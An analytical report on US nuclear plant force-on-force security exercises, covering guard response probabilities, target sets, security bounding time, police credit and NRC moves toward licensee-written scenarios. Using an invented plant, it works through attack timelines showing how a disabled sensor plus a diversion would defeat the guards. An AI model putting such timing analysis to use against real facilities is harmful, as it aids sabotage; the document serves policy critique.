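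The bell curve is the weakest of the three for the guards' response. A practised team rarely responds in half its usual time, but it can easily take three times as long if a gate sticks or the team comes under fire. Attackers can deliberately cause such delays with a diversion or a sniper. The formula treats the two sides' times as unrelated, so it overstates the guards' chances against attackers who plan to delay them.

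### The probability of neutralization

Arriving in time only gives the guards a fight. The probability of neutralization, P(N), is the chance that they win it once they have interrupted the attack. Analysts usually estimate it by running many simulated battles and dividing the guards' wins by the number of battles. The product of the two probabilities is the system effectiveness, P(E):

P(E) = P(I) × P(N)

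If P(N) were 0.9, P(E) at the invented plant would be about 0.89 with the faster guards and 0.69 with the slower ones. A force-on-force exercise produces a single result, so it tests P(E) only once, on one path.

In practice, the guards' chance of winning depends on how and when they arrive, though multiplying the two numbers implies that it doesn't. Suppose four guards fight four attackers, and every survivor on either side is equally likely to make the next kill. If all four guards arrive together, they win half the time. If they arrive in pairs, and the second pair gets there only after the first pair's fight is over, they win about 26 per cent of the time. A response time measured to the first guard's arrival would make the second case look better than the first. The time left also matters, because guards who lose ground can recover it if they arrived with 250 seconds left, but not if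 they arrived with ten.

### From lost equipment to damaged fuel

When PB fails at 450 seconds, the fuel is still intact. Just after shutdown the fuel gives off about 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full-power heat, and an hour later roughly 1.5 per cent. That heat has to boil away the water covering the fuel before the fuel can overheat. This can take from about an hour to most of a day, depending on the reactor and the equipment lost.

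In an exercise, NRC inspectors assume that the loss of a target set will probably lead to significant core damage, according to *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response* (Doane, 2019), a paper that the agency's senior staff official sent to the commissioners. Doane calls target sets a conservative approach and accepts that operators could realistically step in if damage would take many hours to occur.

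Inspectors have good reason to score an exercise by what happens to the equipment rather than by whether the fuel would have survived. Judging the fuel's survival would depend heavily on the licensee's own estimate of the time to core damage. The NRC had no prescribed method for calculating that time, and its staff had seen licensees' calculations vary. Attackers could also shorten the time by breaking a large pipe as well as wrecking the pumps, so that the water drained out instead of slowly boiling away.

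Licensees can still get credit for operators who act during the attack. Doane lists the six conditions in the 2010 edition of the NRC's closed guide to target sets:

- There is enough time to carry out the action.
- Conditions along the way and at the equipment, such as heat or smoke, allow access.
- The attackers cannot interfere.
- The equipment is available and ready to use.
- An approved procedure exists.
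- Staff have trained on that procedure in conditions like those of the attack.

Action H at the invented plant is connecting the fire pump. A written procedure and a full fuel tank would satisfy two of these conditions for it. Keeping the attackers from interfering is much harder, and this is the condition that later NRC proposals would relax.

The 2010 guide based the attackers' timeline only on the distance they had to cover and the delay from passive barriers, as if nobody were shooting at them. In 2019 NRC staff planned to also count the time attackers would lose under fire, which would give operators longer to act and let licensees credit more actions. Gunfire does slow attackers down, but the estimate would then depend on how well the guards fought, so a licensee that was too optimistic about its guards would also overestimate what its operators had time to do.

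### Portable pumps and generators

Plants have more backup equipment than their target sets suggest. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered licensees to prepare for extreme natural events, and the industry responded with a programme called FLEX. Under FLEX, plants rely first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally on supplies from elsewhere. Operators usually have to move or connect the portable equipment before they can use it.

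Licensees may include FLEX pumps in their target sets, but most had not listed all of their FLEX equipment. Doane describes an unwritten practice in which NRC inspectors leave unlisted FLEX equipment out of the mock attack, so the attackers neither destroy it nor use it against the plant. The staff reasoned that attackers with limited resources would concentrate on the plant, and that attacking a storage building farther out might expose them earlier.

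This is reasonable as long as nobody counts the unlisted equipment as part of the defence. If a licensee later argues that a portable pump would have saved the core, it is relying on a pump that the mock attackers could not target.

### Security bounding time

Operators can safely use a portable pump once the attackers have been suppressed. In 2018 the commissioners asked their staff how to give licensees credit for operator actions, FLEX equipment and police. The staff answered with the "security bounding time", which Doane defines as the time from recognizing an attack until the licensee, with police help, has suppressed the attackers enough for operators to work to prevent core damage or spent fuel sabotage. If the core would survive for longer than that, the operators have a chance to save it even though the attackers have disabled the target set.

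The 2019 paper gives the example of a target set whose loss would damage the core after 12 hours, at a site with a security bounding time of six hours. NRC inspectors would no longer choose that set for an exercise. The licensee would still have to list and protect it, and other inspections would still cover it.

The staff proposed two versions of the standard figures. In one, the time was eight hours at sites that police could reach within two hours, and ten hours elsewhere. The staff based these figures on an FBI assessment of tactical teams' response times for every operating reactor site, then added time for the teams to assemble, plan and carry out a mission. The staff assumed that the officers hardly knew the plant and faced attackers beyond what they usually trained for. The figures covered fighting only in the owner-controlled area, outside the inner fence.

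The staff preferred the other version, which took two hours off both figures because attackers lose people and run short of supplies over time. The two-hour reduction was based on expert judgement. Mock attackers had occasionally grown stronger during an exercise by capturing the guards' weapons and equipment, but this had not made the exercises noticeably longer.

A bolder use of the security bounding time would let licensees change their target sets. They could drop a set if the core would remain undamaged past the bounding time, or add operator actions that take place after it. Those later actions would have to meet only five of the six conditions, because the licensee would assume that the attackers could no longer interfere. The Nuclear Energy Institute had proposed a method for calculating a time for each site, supported by police agreements and practice drills. Some NRC staff objected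 that licensees could in effect eliminate target sets by crediting actions that operators might never perform. Others thought that clear guidance and inspection would prevent this.

The objection has force because once a set is off the list, the licensee can move or remove the guards who protected it. If the estimate of the time to core damage was wrong, this leaves a gap in the defence. By contrast, leaving a set out of an exercise reduces what the NRC learns, but the guards still have to protect that set.

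### Eight hours of independent defence

By July 2020 the staff had added a standard figure for how long a licensee should be able to defend a site against the design basis threat without help. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (Hanson, 2020) calls this the "reasonable assurance of protection time" and gives it as eight hours. The figure is based on the layers of protection that NRC rules already require, the attackers' declining strength and the expectation that more help will be available after eight hours. It is not based on measurements of how long guard forces have held out.

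A licensee could then justify a shorter bounding time for its own site by showing that police, or its own off-duty staff, would arrive sooner. *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-20-0070* (Wright, 2021) adds better use of FLEX equipment as another way to justify a shorter time. Analysts would compare the resulting time with the time to core damage for each scenario to decide which equipment the security programme had to cover.

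Under the 2019 definition, the bounding time ended when operators could start their planned actions. The NRC's *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025), a proposed reinterpretation of the security rules, extends it until they have completed those actions. Suppose police and guards suppress the attackers after six hours, connecting a pump takes another hour, and the core would be damaged after six and a half hours. The site would pass under the 2019 definition, with a bounding time of six hours, even though the pump would be connected too late. It would fail under the 2025 definition because its bounding time would be seven hours.

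### Credit for outside police

The commissioners disagreed about whether the existing rules already let licensees count on police. Svinicki (2020), in *Chairman Svinicki Comments on SECY-20-0070*, argues that they did. In this account, the staff had derived a ban from replies to public comments on rules from 2007 and 2009, which did not address the question. The rules themselves required licensees to document police assistance in their contingency plans. Wright largely agreed with this history but wanted a formal notice to clarify the position. Hanson considered the change a significant departure from past practice and thought the agency owed the public an explanation.

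According to an NRC notice, the Commission had previously read its rules to mean that a licensee's defence against the design basis threat could not include help from police. In June 2024 the Commission approved a new interpretation, which the NRC published as a proposal in January 2025. The proposal would allow police to count as part of a site's protection through a site-specific bounding time, but the licensee would remain responsible for the defence.

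Hanson and Wright also disagreed about who should check the licensee's figure. Hanson wanted the NRC to review each one as a licence amendment. Wright preferred the existing process for changing security plans, in which a licensee needs prior approval only if the change makes the plan less effective. The NRC proposal uses the existing process, so a licensee that finds no loss of effectiveness can make the change and report it within two months. The agency promised guidance on how to judge effectiveness, but the licensee would make the first judgement, and it has a financial reason to conclude that fewer guards are enough.

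Neither the licensee nor the NRC can order a police force to turn up or to keep a tactical team ready. The NRC responds that officials will make their best efforts in a real emergency, as its emergency planning rules already presume. That is probably true, but it gives little indication of how quickly officers would arrive or how well they would fight inside a nuclear plant. At NRC meetings in 2018, the FBI stressed that familiarization, which teaches officers about a site's hazards, is no substitute for training, in which they practise under realistic conditions. Under the 2025 proposal, the training rules for plant guards would not apply to the police whose help a licensee counted.

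The June 2026 proposal goes further by allowing some plants to rely on outside responders alone. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' statement *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Lyman objects that local police lack the resources and training to fight modern terrorists, and that their other duties could delay them. The proposal was still not final in late October. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, gHale (2026) reported on October 28 that a different rule, on test data for reactor licences, was the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order behind both.

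Outside police cannot save the target set in the invented attack, because the attackers need only seven and a half minutes and even sites in the NRC's faster group may wait two hours for a police response. Relying on police alone therefore makes sense only if a reactor could lose all the equipment attackers can reach and still avoid harmful consequences until police have retaken the site and operators have finished repairs. Some new designs may meet that test, but a large reactor whose core would be damaged within an hour or two of losing its pumps would not. Such a reactor needs armed guards already on site when the alarm sounds.

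## Choosing the scenario: who sets the difficulty of the attack

Guards who are on site and respond quickly may defeat one attack and lose to another. A force-on-force exercise tests how well they defend one target set against attackers who use routes the planners chose and have some of the capabilities described in the design basis threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges a protective strategy by its ability to protect all of a plant's applicable target sets, but an exercise counts as effective if the guards protect the "selected" one.

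This is a very small sample, because each exercise tests only one plan. The invented plant has one target set with three items and three sets with four. A single team could visit three items in six orders and four items in 24, which makes 78 possible sequences across the four sets. The attackers can also vary where they cross the fence, what they carry and whether they split up, so the number of possible plans is higher still.

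A pass is good evidence if the planners looked for the hardest attack, because guards who can beat that one would probably beat easier ones. Suppose the guards could defeat nine of the ten most plausible attacks. A planner who found the tenth would see the guards lose, but a planner who wanted them to win could pick any of the other nine, and each would look like a fair test to an observer.

### From target set to mission

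Planners first choose the target set. They then choose the attack vectors, meaning the directions and methods the attackers will use to reach it. They also choose which attributes of the design basis threat to include, such as a vehicle bomb or help from an insider. At the invented plant, they might choose the target set {T, PA, PB}, a crossing of the north fence, and an insider who has disabled the fence sensor.

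The mission narrative turns these choices into a plan that sets out who breaches which door, in what order, and what the team does if guards block the way. The controller matrix then lists, for each referee, where to be, what to expect and how to represent anything the attackers only simulate.

Small decisions in these documents can change the result. In the earlier example, guards who needed 350 seconds to respond to an alarm at T's door arrived ten seconds too late. If the planners allowed the attackers 90 seconds to break through each door instead of 60, the alarm would come at 140 seconds and the same guards would arrive at 490, 50 seconds before the attackers could finish at 540.

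Licensees can object to a scenario before exercise week, under a process the industry drafted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the first version, dated January 2012, and received a revision in May 2025, according to its *Response to the Nuclear Energy Institute's Request for a Fee Exemption* (2025). The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote that a November 2024 public meeting on the realism of exercises had identified a need to review how the two sides settle disputes over scenarios. The Institute also writes the guideline on controllers' responsibilities, and the NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) lists a closed meeting that April on the guideline's seventh revision. The industry therefore had a good deal of influence over the rules of the exercise, even though NRC inspectors wrote the attacks.

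### Three safeguards against a rigged test

The law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest, and NRC staff name three measures that do this. An independent mock adversary force plays the attackers, the NRC supplies standardized laser gear, and NRC inspectors write the scenarios with minimal involvement from the licensee. Without these measures, a licensee could benefit if the attackers held back, the gear failed to register hits on its guards, or the scenario was easy. The NRC uses none of the three when it observes an exercise that the licensee runs itself.

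The laser gear has caused the least argument. The Nuclear Energy Institute told the NRC that the industry would rather keep using the agency's gear than develop voluntary standards for plants' own gear.

The attackers are a much older source of dispute. The Institute's team is the Composite Adversary Force, and Entergy and NextEra manage the Joint Composite Adversary Force. In October 2019 the commissioners allowed more industry-managed teams, and a licensee may now set up its own if NRC staff approve it. An "independent" team is therefore separate from the guards it tests but still managed by the industry that employs them.

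Lyman writes that before 2001 the NRC chose the attack scenarios using intelligence information, with help from contractors who had served in special forces. The industry wanted plants to run their own exercises while the NRC watched. Orrik, who led the NRC's test team, called this a "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford" in a second dissent. Lyman says the agency was on course to adopt the idea anyway when the September 2001 attacks made it politically unpopular.

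The industry's own account, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025), also says that the attacks interrupted a nearly finished rule to end NRC-led exercises. It traces the idea to a 1999 staff paper and lists a formal industry request in 2014, a legal analysis that the commissioners ordered in 2016 and a proposed pilot in 2017. Lyman adds that in 2018 the commissioners told their staff not to abolish the programme.

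Industry employees can play the attackers fairly well if someone else writes their orders and soldiers with commando experience watch them prepare. A team that performed badly on purpose would have to do it in front of those advisers. But the advisers can judge only how well the team carried out its plan. If the plan is easy to defend against, even attackers who try their best will lose.

### The Energy Department's catalogue

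The Department of Energy guards nuclear weapons material and also tests its sites with mock attacks. NRC staff began comparing methods with the department and a Pentagon agency in 2024. The staff found that the three bodies used largely the same methods but differed in how they used threat-based scenarios.

At an Energy Department site, a local team of vulnerability analysts writes a catalogue of attack scenarios for that site. The site's federal security official approves the scenarios, and they stay in the catalogue until they no longer apply. When assessors from the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments test the site, they select a scenario from the catalogue.

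This arrangement uses the site's knowledge of its own buildings without letting the site choose its own test. Guards who may face any attack in the catalogue have to prepare for all of them. However, the assessors can only select attacks that the local analysts have included. NRC staff used the process as a model for giving licensees a larger role, though they did not think it fitted their own programme exactly, because the department's sites belong to the government.

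### A cap on threat attributes

The department also scores its scenarios with a tool called the Graded Adversary Scenario Scoring Matrix. The working group recommended a version for the NRC, adjusted for differences between the two agencies' threats. The score would limit how many attributes of the design basis threat one scenario could combine. In February 2026, NRC staff notified the commissioners that they planned to do this, treating it as a step that needed no vote.

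The staff wanted scenarios built from the attributes that intelligence suggests are most probable, and that a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat. They also expected simpler attacks to involve fewer artificial elements. These are fair aims, because a scenario with many simulated bombs, diversions and insiders may produce a result that nobody trusts.

Attributes can be much more dangerous together than separately. At the invented plant, for example, the attackers need 450 seconds. A disabled fence sensor delays the first alarm to 110 seconds, and a diversion slows the guards' response from 200 seconds to 350.

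| Attributes in the scenario | First alarm (seconds) | Guards in position (seconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled sensor only | 110 | 310 | In time, by 140 seconds |
| Diversion only | 0 | 350 | In time, by 100 seconds |
| Both | 110 | 460 | Too late, by 10 seconds |

If the cap allowed only one of these attributes at a time, the guards could pass two exercises and never face the combined attack that would beat them. The licensee would still be legally required to defend against both at once, because the cap changes the exercise but not the design basis threat. NRC staff acknowledged that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat, which would be true at this plant.

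A maximum score also does not prevent scenarios that are too easy. As long as the NRC selects the attributes, its inspectors can keep each scenario's score close to the maximum. If licensees start selecting them, a minimum score will matter at least as much as a maximum.

The industry is writing the scoring method, and NRC staff said they would evaluate it before endorsing it. The Nuclear Energy Institute planned to submit it in February 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2026) lists a closed meeting between the two on 24 March, still about a "planned submittal". The commission's *Pre-submittal Meeting for NEI Scoring Methodology* (2026), which announced a second closed meeting on 22 April, used the same phrase. By 7 July the NRC was describing a scoring method as part of its new force-on-force procedure. It has not made public how many points each attribute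 carries or what the cap is.

### Tactics that the NRC will no longer test live

NRC staff also told the commissioners that they would stop live tests of some tactics that are hard to simulate. Their example was the unattended opening, a narrow pathway through a security boundary, which might be a drain or a duct. If mock attackers can't safely crawl through a real drain, the controllers have to decide when the attackers emerge at the far end, and the guards get no chance to hear or shoot at them on the way. The staff said such tests had produced unfair fights. The industry added that they had led to indeterminate results and taken a lot of work to set up.

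Inspectors would assess the openings during other security inspections instead of in live tests. They can measure a drain, look at the bars across it and judge whether a person could get through. This may be a better check of the opening itself than a badly simulated crawl.

But an inspection of the drain can't test how the guards would cope if someone got through. At the invented plant, the guards lose 110 seconds of warning when attackers bypass the fence sensor. An exercise could still test the guards' response without simulating the crawl, by starting with the attackers already inside the fence. The other inspections are also shrinking. The proposal that moved these tactics out of the exercise would have cut the average time spent on all security inspections at a plant from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170.

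### The April 2026 decision

In April 2026, the Commission voted to let licensees write the scenario. Under the staff's design, the NRC selects the target sets, attack vectors and threat attributes. The licensee uses them to write the scenario, the mission narrative and the controller matrix, which the NRC then reviews and approves. Licensees can leave the writing to the NRC, but the staff expected most or all of them to do it themselves. For an inspection with two exercises, the staff estimated that NRC inspectors would spend 32 hours approving a licensee's scenarios, compared with 96 hours developing their own.

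The larger change comes after the 2026–2028 cycle, when the NRC will move to observing a single licensee-run exercise. In its memorandum, the NRC tells staff to work with outside parties on any problems from "moving away" from the agency's laser gear and from mock adversary forces. All three safeguards that NRC staff named are therefore in question. The staff must describe their transition plan by June 2028.

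| Part of the exercise | Before July 2026 | Licensee takes the new option | After the 2026–2028 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target set | NRC | NRC | NRC, according to a senior official |
| Attack vectors and threat attributes | NRC | NRC | Not settled |
| Scenario | NRC | Licensee, with NRC approval | Licensee, NRC approval not settled |
| Mission narrative | Mock attackers, with NRC approval | Licensee, with NRC approval | Licensee, NRC approval not settled |
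| Controller matrix | Licensee | Licensee, with NRC approval | Licensee, NRC approval not settled |
| Attackers | Industry-managed team under NRC standards | Industry-managed team under NRC standards | Not settled |
| Laser gear | NRC | NRC | Not settled |

Jeremy Groom, then acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, said in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) that the agency would never release all control to the licensee. The NRC would still pick the target, and the licensee would have some input on the planning and on how the attackers break through barriers.

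The commissioners also want cheaper ways to observe exercises, such as using fewer inspectors and more remote technology, and sampling what the guards, attackers and controllers do. They instruct the agency to adjust its oversight promptly if licensees' performance declines significantly. But if the attacks also got easier, guards could get worse without their results changing, so the NRC would need a separate measure of how hard each attack was. The scoring matrix could provide one if inspectors recorded every scenario's score and compared it with earlier years.

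### The case for giving licensees the pen

NRC staff argued that giving licensees more say in the scenarios would make mock attacks more consistent with the agency's other tests. Licensees already write the scenarios for their emergency exercises, in which plant staff respond to a simulated accident, and can choose to take a larger part in preparing operators' licensing exams. The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) requires inspectors to review each emergency scenario and allots 10 to 12 hours for the review. NRC staff also hoped that licensees would explore conditions that exercises had not usually tested and put less effort into disputing the plan.

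Emergency exercises are an imperfect precedent. A simulated pipe break follows the laws of physics whoever writes the script, so a reviewer can check the sequence of events against an engineering model. The difficulty of an armed attack depends on how cleverly the attackers exploit weaknesses in the defence. A reviewer can see whether a proposed attack is allowed and plausible, but would have to redo most of the planning to know whether a much better one exists. Under the staff's estimate, two people would have two days for this.

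Groom argued that licensees know their buildings better than the NRC does and will make the scenarios more realistic. They do know their buildings better. A plant's security manager may know which door sticks and which guard post has a poor view. But the manager also has to pay for the repair if a mock attack exposes one of these problems, and so may prefer a realistic scenario that avoids them.

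In March 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute proposed that licensees write the scenarios, with the NRC specifying the attributes and approving the result. By July it was asking the NRC to end NRC-led exercises at operating plants, and in September it said it would accept shared scenario writing if the NRC refused. The Institute argued that NRC-led exercises duplicate the drills that licensees already run under NRC observation. It said that preparing for one temporarily doubles the security staff, and that ending them would save thousands of hours of labour. It also said that the observed drills would find the same weaknesses, and that independent adversary teams and NRC oversight would keep the tests objective. It cited a 2009 audit by the NRC's inspector general to support using such teams as a remedy for bias.

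The cost argument is sound, since two complete guard forces are expensive. The assurance about objectivity is harder to accept now, because the Commission has told its staff to plan a move away from the adversary teams it relies on. The comparison with the Energy Department also supports less than the Institute claims, because sites there write scenarios but federal assessors choose which one the guards will face.

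NRC staff saw some of these problems. They warned that scenario quality could vary from plant to plant, that disagreements over scenarios could create a new kind of dispute for managers to resolve, and that the public might doubt the independence of a test the licensee had helped to design. To address these problems, they proposed guidance, training and NRC approval of each scenario. They also proposed two exercises run by the NRC. Lyman points out that their paper did not offer the commissioners the option of only observing.

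### Objections to licensee-run exercises

Lyman's main objection is that plants would stage their own tests. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compares the future exercises to professional wrestling, with plant managers and staff in charge while the NRC passively observes. The statement blames years of lobbying by the Nuclear Energy Institute and calls the potential for conflicts of interest unacceptable.

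The NRC responds, as Gardner (2026) reported for Reuters, that conflicts of interest matter much less once the exercises focus on training and no longer end in a pass or a fail. This is partly true, because a licensee that cannot officially fail has less reason to arrange a win and may be more willing to try an attack that worries it. But it still has money at stake, because it may have to pay for more guards or stronger doors if an exercise exposes a weakness. And if an exercise is mainly training, a good result is weaker evidence that the plant could defeat the attackers it is legally required to be able to defeat.

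Whether the NRC would be a passive observer depends on decisions it has not yet made. The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the revised process keeps the agency's authority to review and approve scenarios. If that continues after 2028, and the NRC also picks the target as Groom said, the wrestling comparison goes too far, because choosing the target gives the agency real influence over the attack's difficulty. The comparison would be much more accurate if the licensee also chose the route, the attributes and the attackers.

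Lyman also thinks the plan breaks the law. The statute requires the Commission to "conduct" security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises. The Nuclear Energy Institute reads this as allowing the NRC to evaluate exercises that licensees lead, and the wording permits that reading because it does not say who must run the exercises. The statute's requirement to mitigate conflicts of interest is a greater obstacle. The Commission can decide what mitigation is necessary, but it would have to explain why it could do without measures that its own staff had named as the safeguards against such conflicts.

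Since the vote, the NRC has adopted a new procedure that includes the larger role for licensees, and it took effect in July. The NRC has also abolished the Office of Nuclear Security and Incident Response, which had handled the talks on scoring. UCS criticized the office's abolition in June, and Lyman raised both changes again in September, just before the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks.

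## When the defenders pass: stopping the attackers before the last element is lost

Guards pass a force-on-force exercise if they keep the attackers from completing the selected target set, which means putting all its elements (items of equipment and operator actions) out of action. Judging this requires knowing which elements the attackers have put out of action and when the guards stopped them. An exercise has no wrecked pumps or real casualties to show this, so it relies on laser gear, props and referees.

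### Lasers, props and referees

The NRC's *Licensee-Owned Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement Systems Used During Force-on-Force Inspections* (2020) sets standards for plants that want to use their own laser gear and blank-firing weapons. The firing pin must sit 3 millimetres off centre so it misses the primer of a live round, and the magazine must not accept live ammunition. If a live round still went off, six holes in the barrel would vent the gas and stop the bullet within about six inches. The gear must also log the time of each simulated death, whether a laser or a controller caused it, how many rounds each player fired and any near misses.

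The Department of Energy has published its *Rules of Engagement for Exercise Players* for its own sites. Nuclear plants may differ in the details, but their controllers face the same problems. Under the department's rules, controllers use lasers to determine who is dead whenever possible and step in when the lasers give misleading results. For example, thick foliage may block a laser but not a bullet. A controller tells a player who is under fire behind such "false cover" to move, and declares the player dead if he or she doesn't. Players within 10 feet of each other may not fire at all. Instead, one of them shouts "danger close", and a controller decides whether one or both have died. Controllers can revive a player only if they have overwhelming evidence that the kill was invalid.

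Simulating explosives takes more acting. To blow open a door, attackers place a mock charge of the right size and weight, move to where they would be sheltered from the blast, and wait for a controller to make the sound of the explosion. When a player throws a mock grenade, a controller counts four seconds and announces the explosion. Anyone within five metres who lacks adequate cover counts as killed. A player who wants to disable a vehicle acts out as much of the method as possible and describes the rest, and a controller decides whether it would have worked.

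Controllers at a nuclear plant need a similar way to decide whether a pump counts as lost. They also have to tell the alarm stations about simulated explosions. The NRC's *Performance Evaluation Program*, an inspection procedure for exercises that new and restarting plants run themselves, mentions "bomb cards" that generate simulated alarms for this purpose.

Safety rules restrict both sides. The Energy Department forbids hand-to-hand fighting, grabbing an opponent's weapon and ramming vehicles, and players must obey the site's speed limits. Anyone who sees a serious danger can freeze the exercise. A controller can also call a hold to correct a problem or introduce something that players cannot simulate, and everyone affected must then stand still and stay off the radio. Players counted as dead must lie down and stay silent, but players still in the exercise may take their weapons, ammunition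 and radios.

At nuclear plants, controllers settle encounters and disputes during the exercise, but NRC inspectors decide the overall result, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). At the time, NRC contractors shadowed the attackers, and NRC staff compared the guards' movements with their expected response times, because an unexpected movement might mean someone had leaked the attack plan.

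A close result can depend on two kinds of evidence. The laser log records when the last attacker died, but the NRC standards do not require it to record damage to equipment, so a controller has to rule on when the last pump failed.

### Effective, ineffective and indeterminate

The NRC defines three outcomes in Inspection Manual Chapter 0609, Appendix E, Part II, which it issued in September 2025 and put into effect on 1 January 2026:

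- An exercise is effective if the protective strategy protected the selected target set from simulated destruction and compromise, in order to prevent significant core damage and spent fuel sabotage.
- It is ineffective if the strategy failed to protect the set adequately and the attackers destroyed or compromised all of its elements.
- It is indeterminate if one or more anomalies skewed the results so much that inspectors could not determine the outcome.

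For exercises in 2025, the NRC used a fourth label, "marginal", whose criteria it had added to the manual in 2012. An exercise was marginal if the guards prevented the loss of a complete target set but did not neutralize the attackers before some elements of the set were lost. The agency removed the label when it rewrote the chapter. In the revision history, it attributes the rewrite to the cut from two NRC exercises to one and gives no separate reason for removing "marginal".

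Nuclear News reported that the agency decided in April 2026 to drop the remaining labels too. The definitions are still useful because they show what the NRC counted as a successful defence.

The definitions leave it unclear how to rate one common result. Suppose the attackers destroy one of the three pumps in a target set before the guards stop them. The exercise can't be ineffective, because that label requires the loss of every element, and it isn't indeterminate, because what happened is known. That leaves "effective", which fits the idea of a target set, because the fuel stays safe as long as one element survives.

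This reading is an inference from the wording, since the 2026 text does not mention partial loss. On a stricter reading, guards have not "protected the selected target set" if attackers destroy part of it. Partial loss would then have no label, which the NRC is unlikely to have intended.

An effective exercise can still expose mistakes. If the guards lost a pump because two of them ran to the wrong post, inspectors could record the error as a performance deficiency and grade it under the general rules for security findings.

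### Why killing the attackers is neither required nor enough

None of the three definitions requires the guards to kill anyone. Guards who hold a door until the attackers give up have protected the target set as well as if they had shot every attacker. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2006 that the NRC commissioners had supported a clarification that plants need not "defeat" an attack. The commissioners were concerned that a duty to defeat attacks could require private guards to use offensive tactics that the law does not allow them. A plant's duty was to prevent the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment.

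Section 73.55(b) still requires licensees to be able to neutralize attackers. One practical reason is that the definition of an effective exercise has no time limit. If one attacker is still alive and one pump is still running, the target set is safe only for the moment. Someone has to decide when to end the exercise, and the obvious point is when no attacker can continue.

But neutralizing the attackers counts only if it happens before the last element of the set is lost. Shooting them afterwards does not undo their success, because saboteurs who are willing to die do not need to escape. Shooting them earlier may not be enough either. If an attacker attaches a timed charge to the last pump and is killed ten seconds before it is due to explode, the guards still lose by the wording of the test unless they remove the charge in time.

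The definitions don't mention guard casualties either. Casualties affect the result only by leaving fewer guards to defend equipment such as pumps. An exercise could still be effective if nine of a plant's ten armed responders were ruled dead, as long as the tenth stopped the last attacker in time. It would be ineffective if all ten survived but arrived too late.

This makes sense for sabotage, where a damaged core could harm far more people than the gunfight would. But the outcome is a very crude measure of the guard force's condition, since a plant with one surviving guard would be in no state to meet a second attack.

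For licensees' own exercises, the NRC considers more than the final result. Its procedure for new and restarting plants lists five key elements: enough responders, timely response, protected positions, suitable weapons, and preventing the attackers from sabotaging all the components of "any target set". The guards could prevent the sabotage but fail another element, for example by fighting in the open. If the licensee finds that this failure weakens its protective strategy, it must still enter the problem in its system for correcting deficiencies.

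The word "any" in that list is also broader than "selected" in the definitions of exercise outcomes. At the invented plant, attackers sent to destroy {T, PA, PB} might instead destroy T, cut the grid connection and destroy both diesels. That would cause core damage through a different target set and leave PA and PB undamaged. Read literally, the 2026 definitions do not cover this case, though it is unlikely in practice because the mock attackers follow an approved mission plan.

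### Four endings at the invented plant

Take again the attack on {T, PA, PB}, in which the pumps fail at 150, 300 and 450 seconds if nobody intervenes. It could end in four ways:

- **No element lost.** Guards posted near T stop the attackers at its door at 100 seconds.
- **One element lost.** T fails at 150 seconds. The guards are in position at 200 and stop the attackers outside PA at 240.
- **All elements lost.** PB fails at 450 seconds. The guards get into position at 460 and have killed every attacker by 500.
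- **A win outside the plan.** Two guards assigned to PB leave their posts without orders and happen to meet the attackers on the way to T. They kill all of them at 40 seconds.

| Ending | Under the 2025 scheme | Under the 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| No element lost | Effective | Effective |
| One element lost | Marginal | Effective, by inference |
| All elements lost, then all attackers killed | Ineffective | Ineffective |
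| Attackers stopped by guards acting outside the plan | Indeterminate, if this skewed the result | Indeterminate, if this skewed the result |

Only the second ending gets a different label under the 2026 text, but it covers a wide range of results. If the guards stopped the attackers at 449 seconds, with two pumps gone and the third a second from failure, the exercise would have been marginal in 2025. Under the 2026 text it would be effective, the same as an exercise in which the attackers never got through T's door. If the guards stopped them two seconds later, it would be ineffective under either scheme. Without "marginal", people who see only the label can't tell that the guards nearly failed.

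It was not a very good warning, though, because a licensee may deliberately give up part of a target set. Suppose the mock attackers went after {T, PA, O, DB}, and the licensee had decided not to defend O, the grid connection outside the fence. The attackers cut O at once, and the guards stopped them before they reached anything else. The defence worked as planned, but under the 2025 wording it would have been marginal because one element was lost before the guards neutralized the attackers.

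The time left when the guards stopped the last attacker would be a better measure of how close they came to losing. They had 210 seconds left in the second ending and one second left in the near miss. Inspectors could estimate this time from the laser log and the attackers' planned timeline, and record it whether or not the exercise had a label.

### When a win does not count

Guards can kill every attacker and save every pump and still not get a clear pass. The NRC considers an exercise indeterminate if, for example, responders stop the attackers with procedures or practices that neither the protective strategy nor their training anticipated. The exercise is meant to show whether the strategy works. If two guards win by leaving their posts, inspectors learn little about what would happen on another shift if the guards stayed where the plan put them.

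Guards may also improvise in ways that work only in an exercise. GAO staff watched one inspection in which guards left their bullet-resistant posts outside the buildings and moved indoors once they had counted as many attackers as the design basis threat includes. This left nobody covering a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, the guards could not have known whether more attackers were coming.

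The rule has a drawback, because a good guard force should be able to adapt when a plan fails. A sensible inspector would not call an exercise indeterminate just because a guard chose a better firing position. The manual requires a significant effect on the result, but it largely leaves inspectors to judge what counts as significant.

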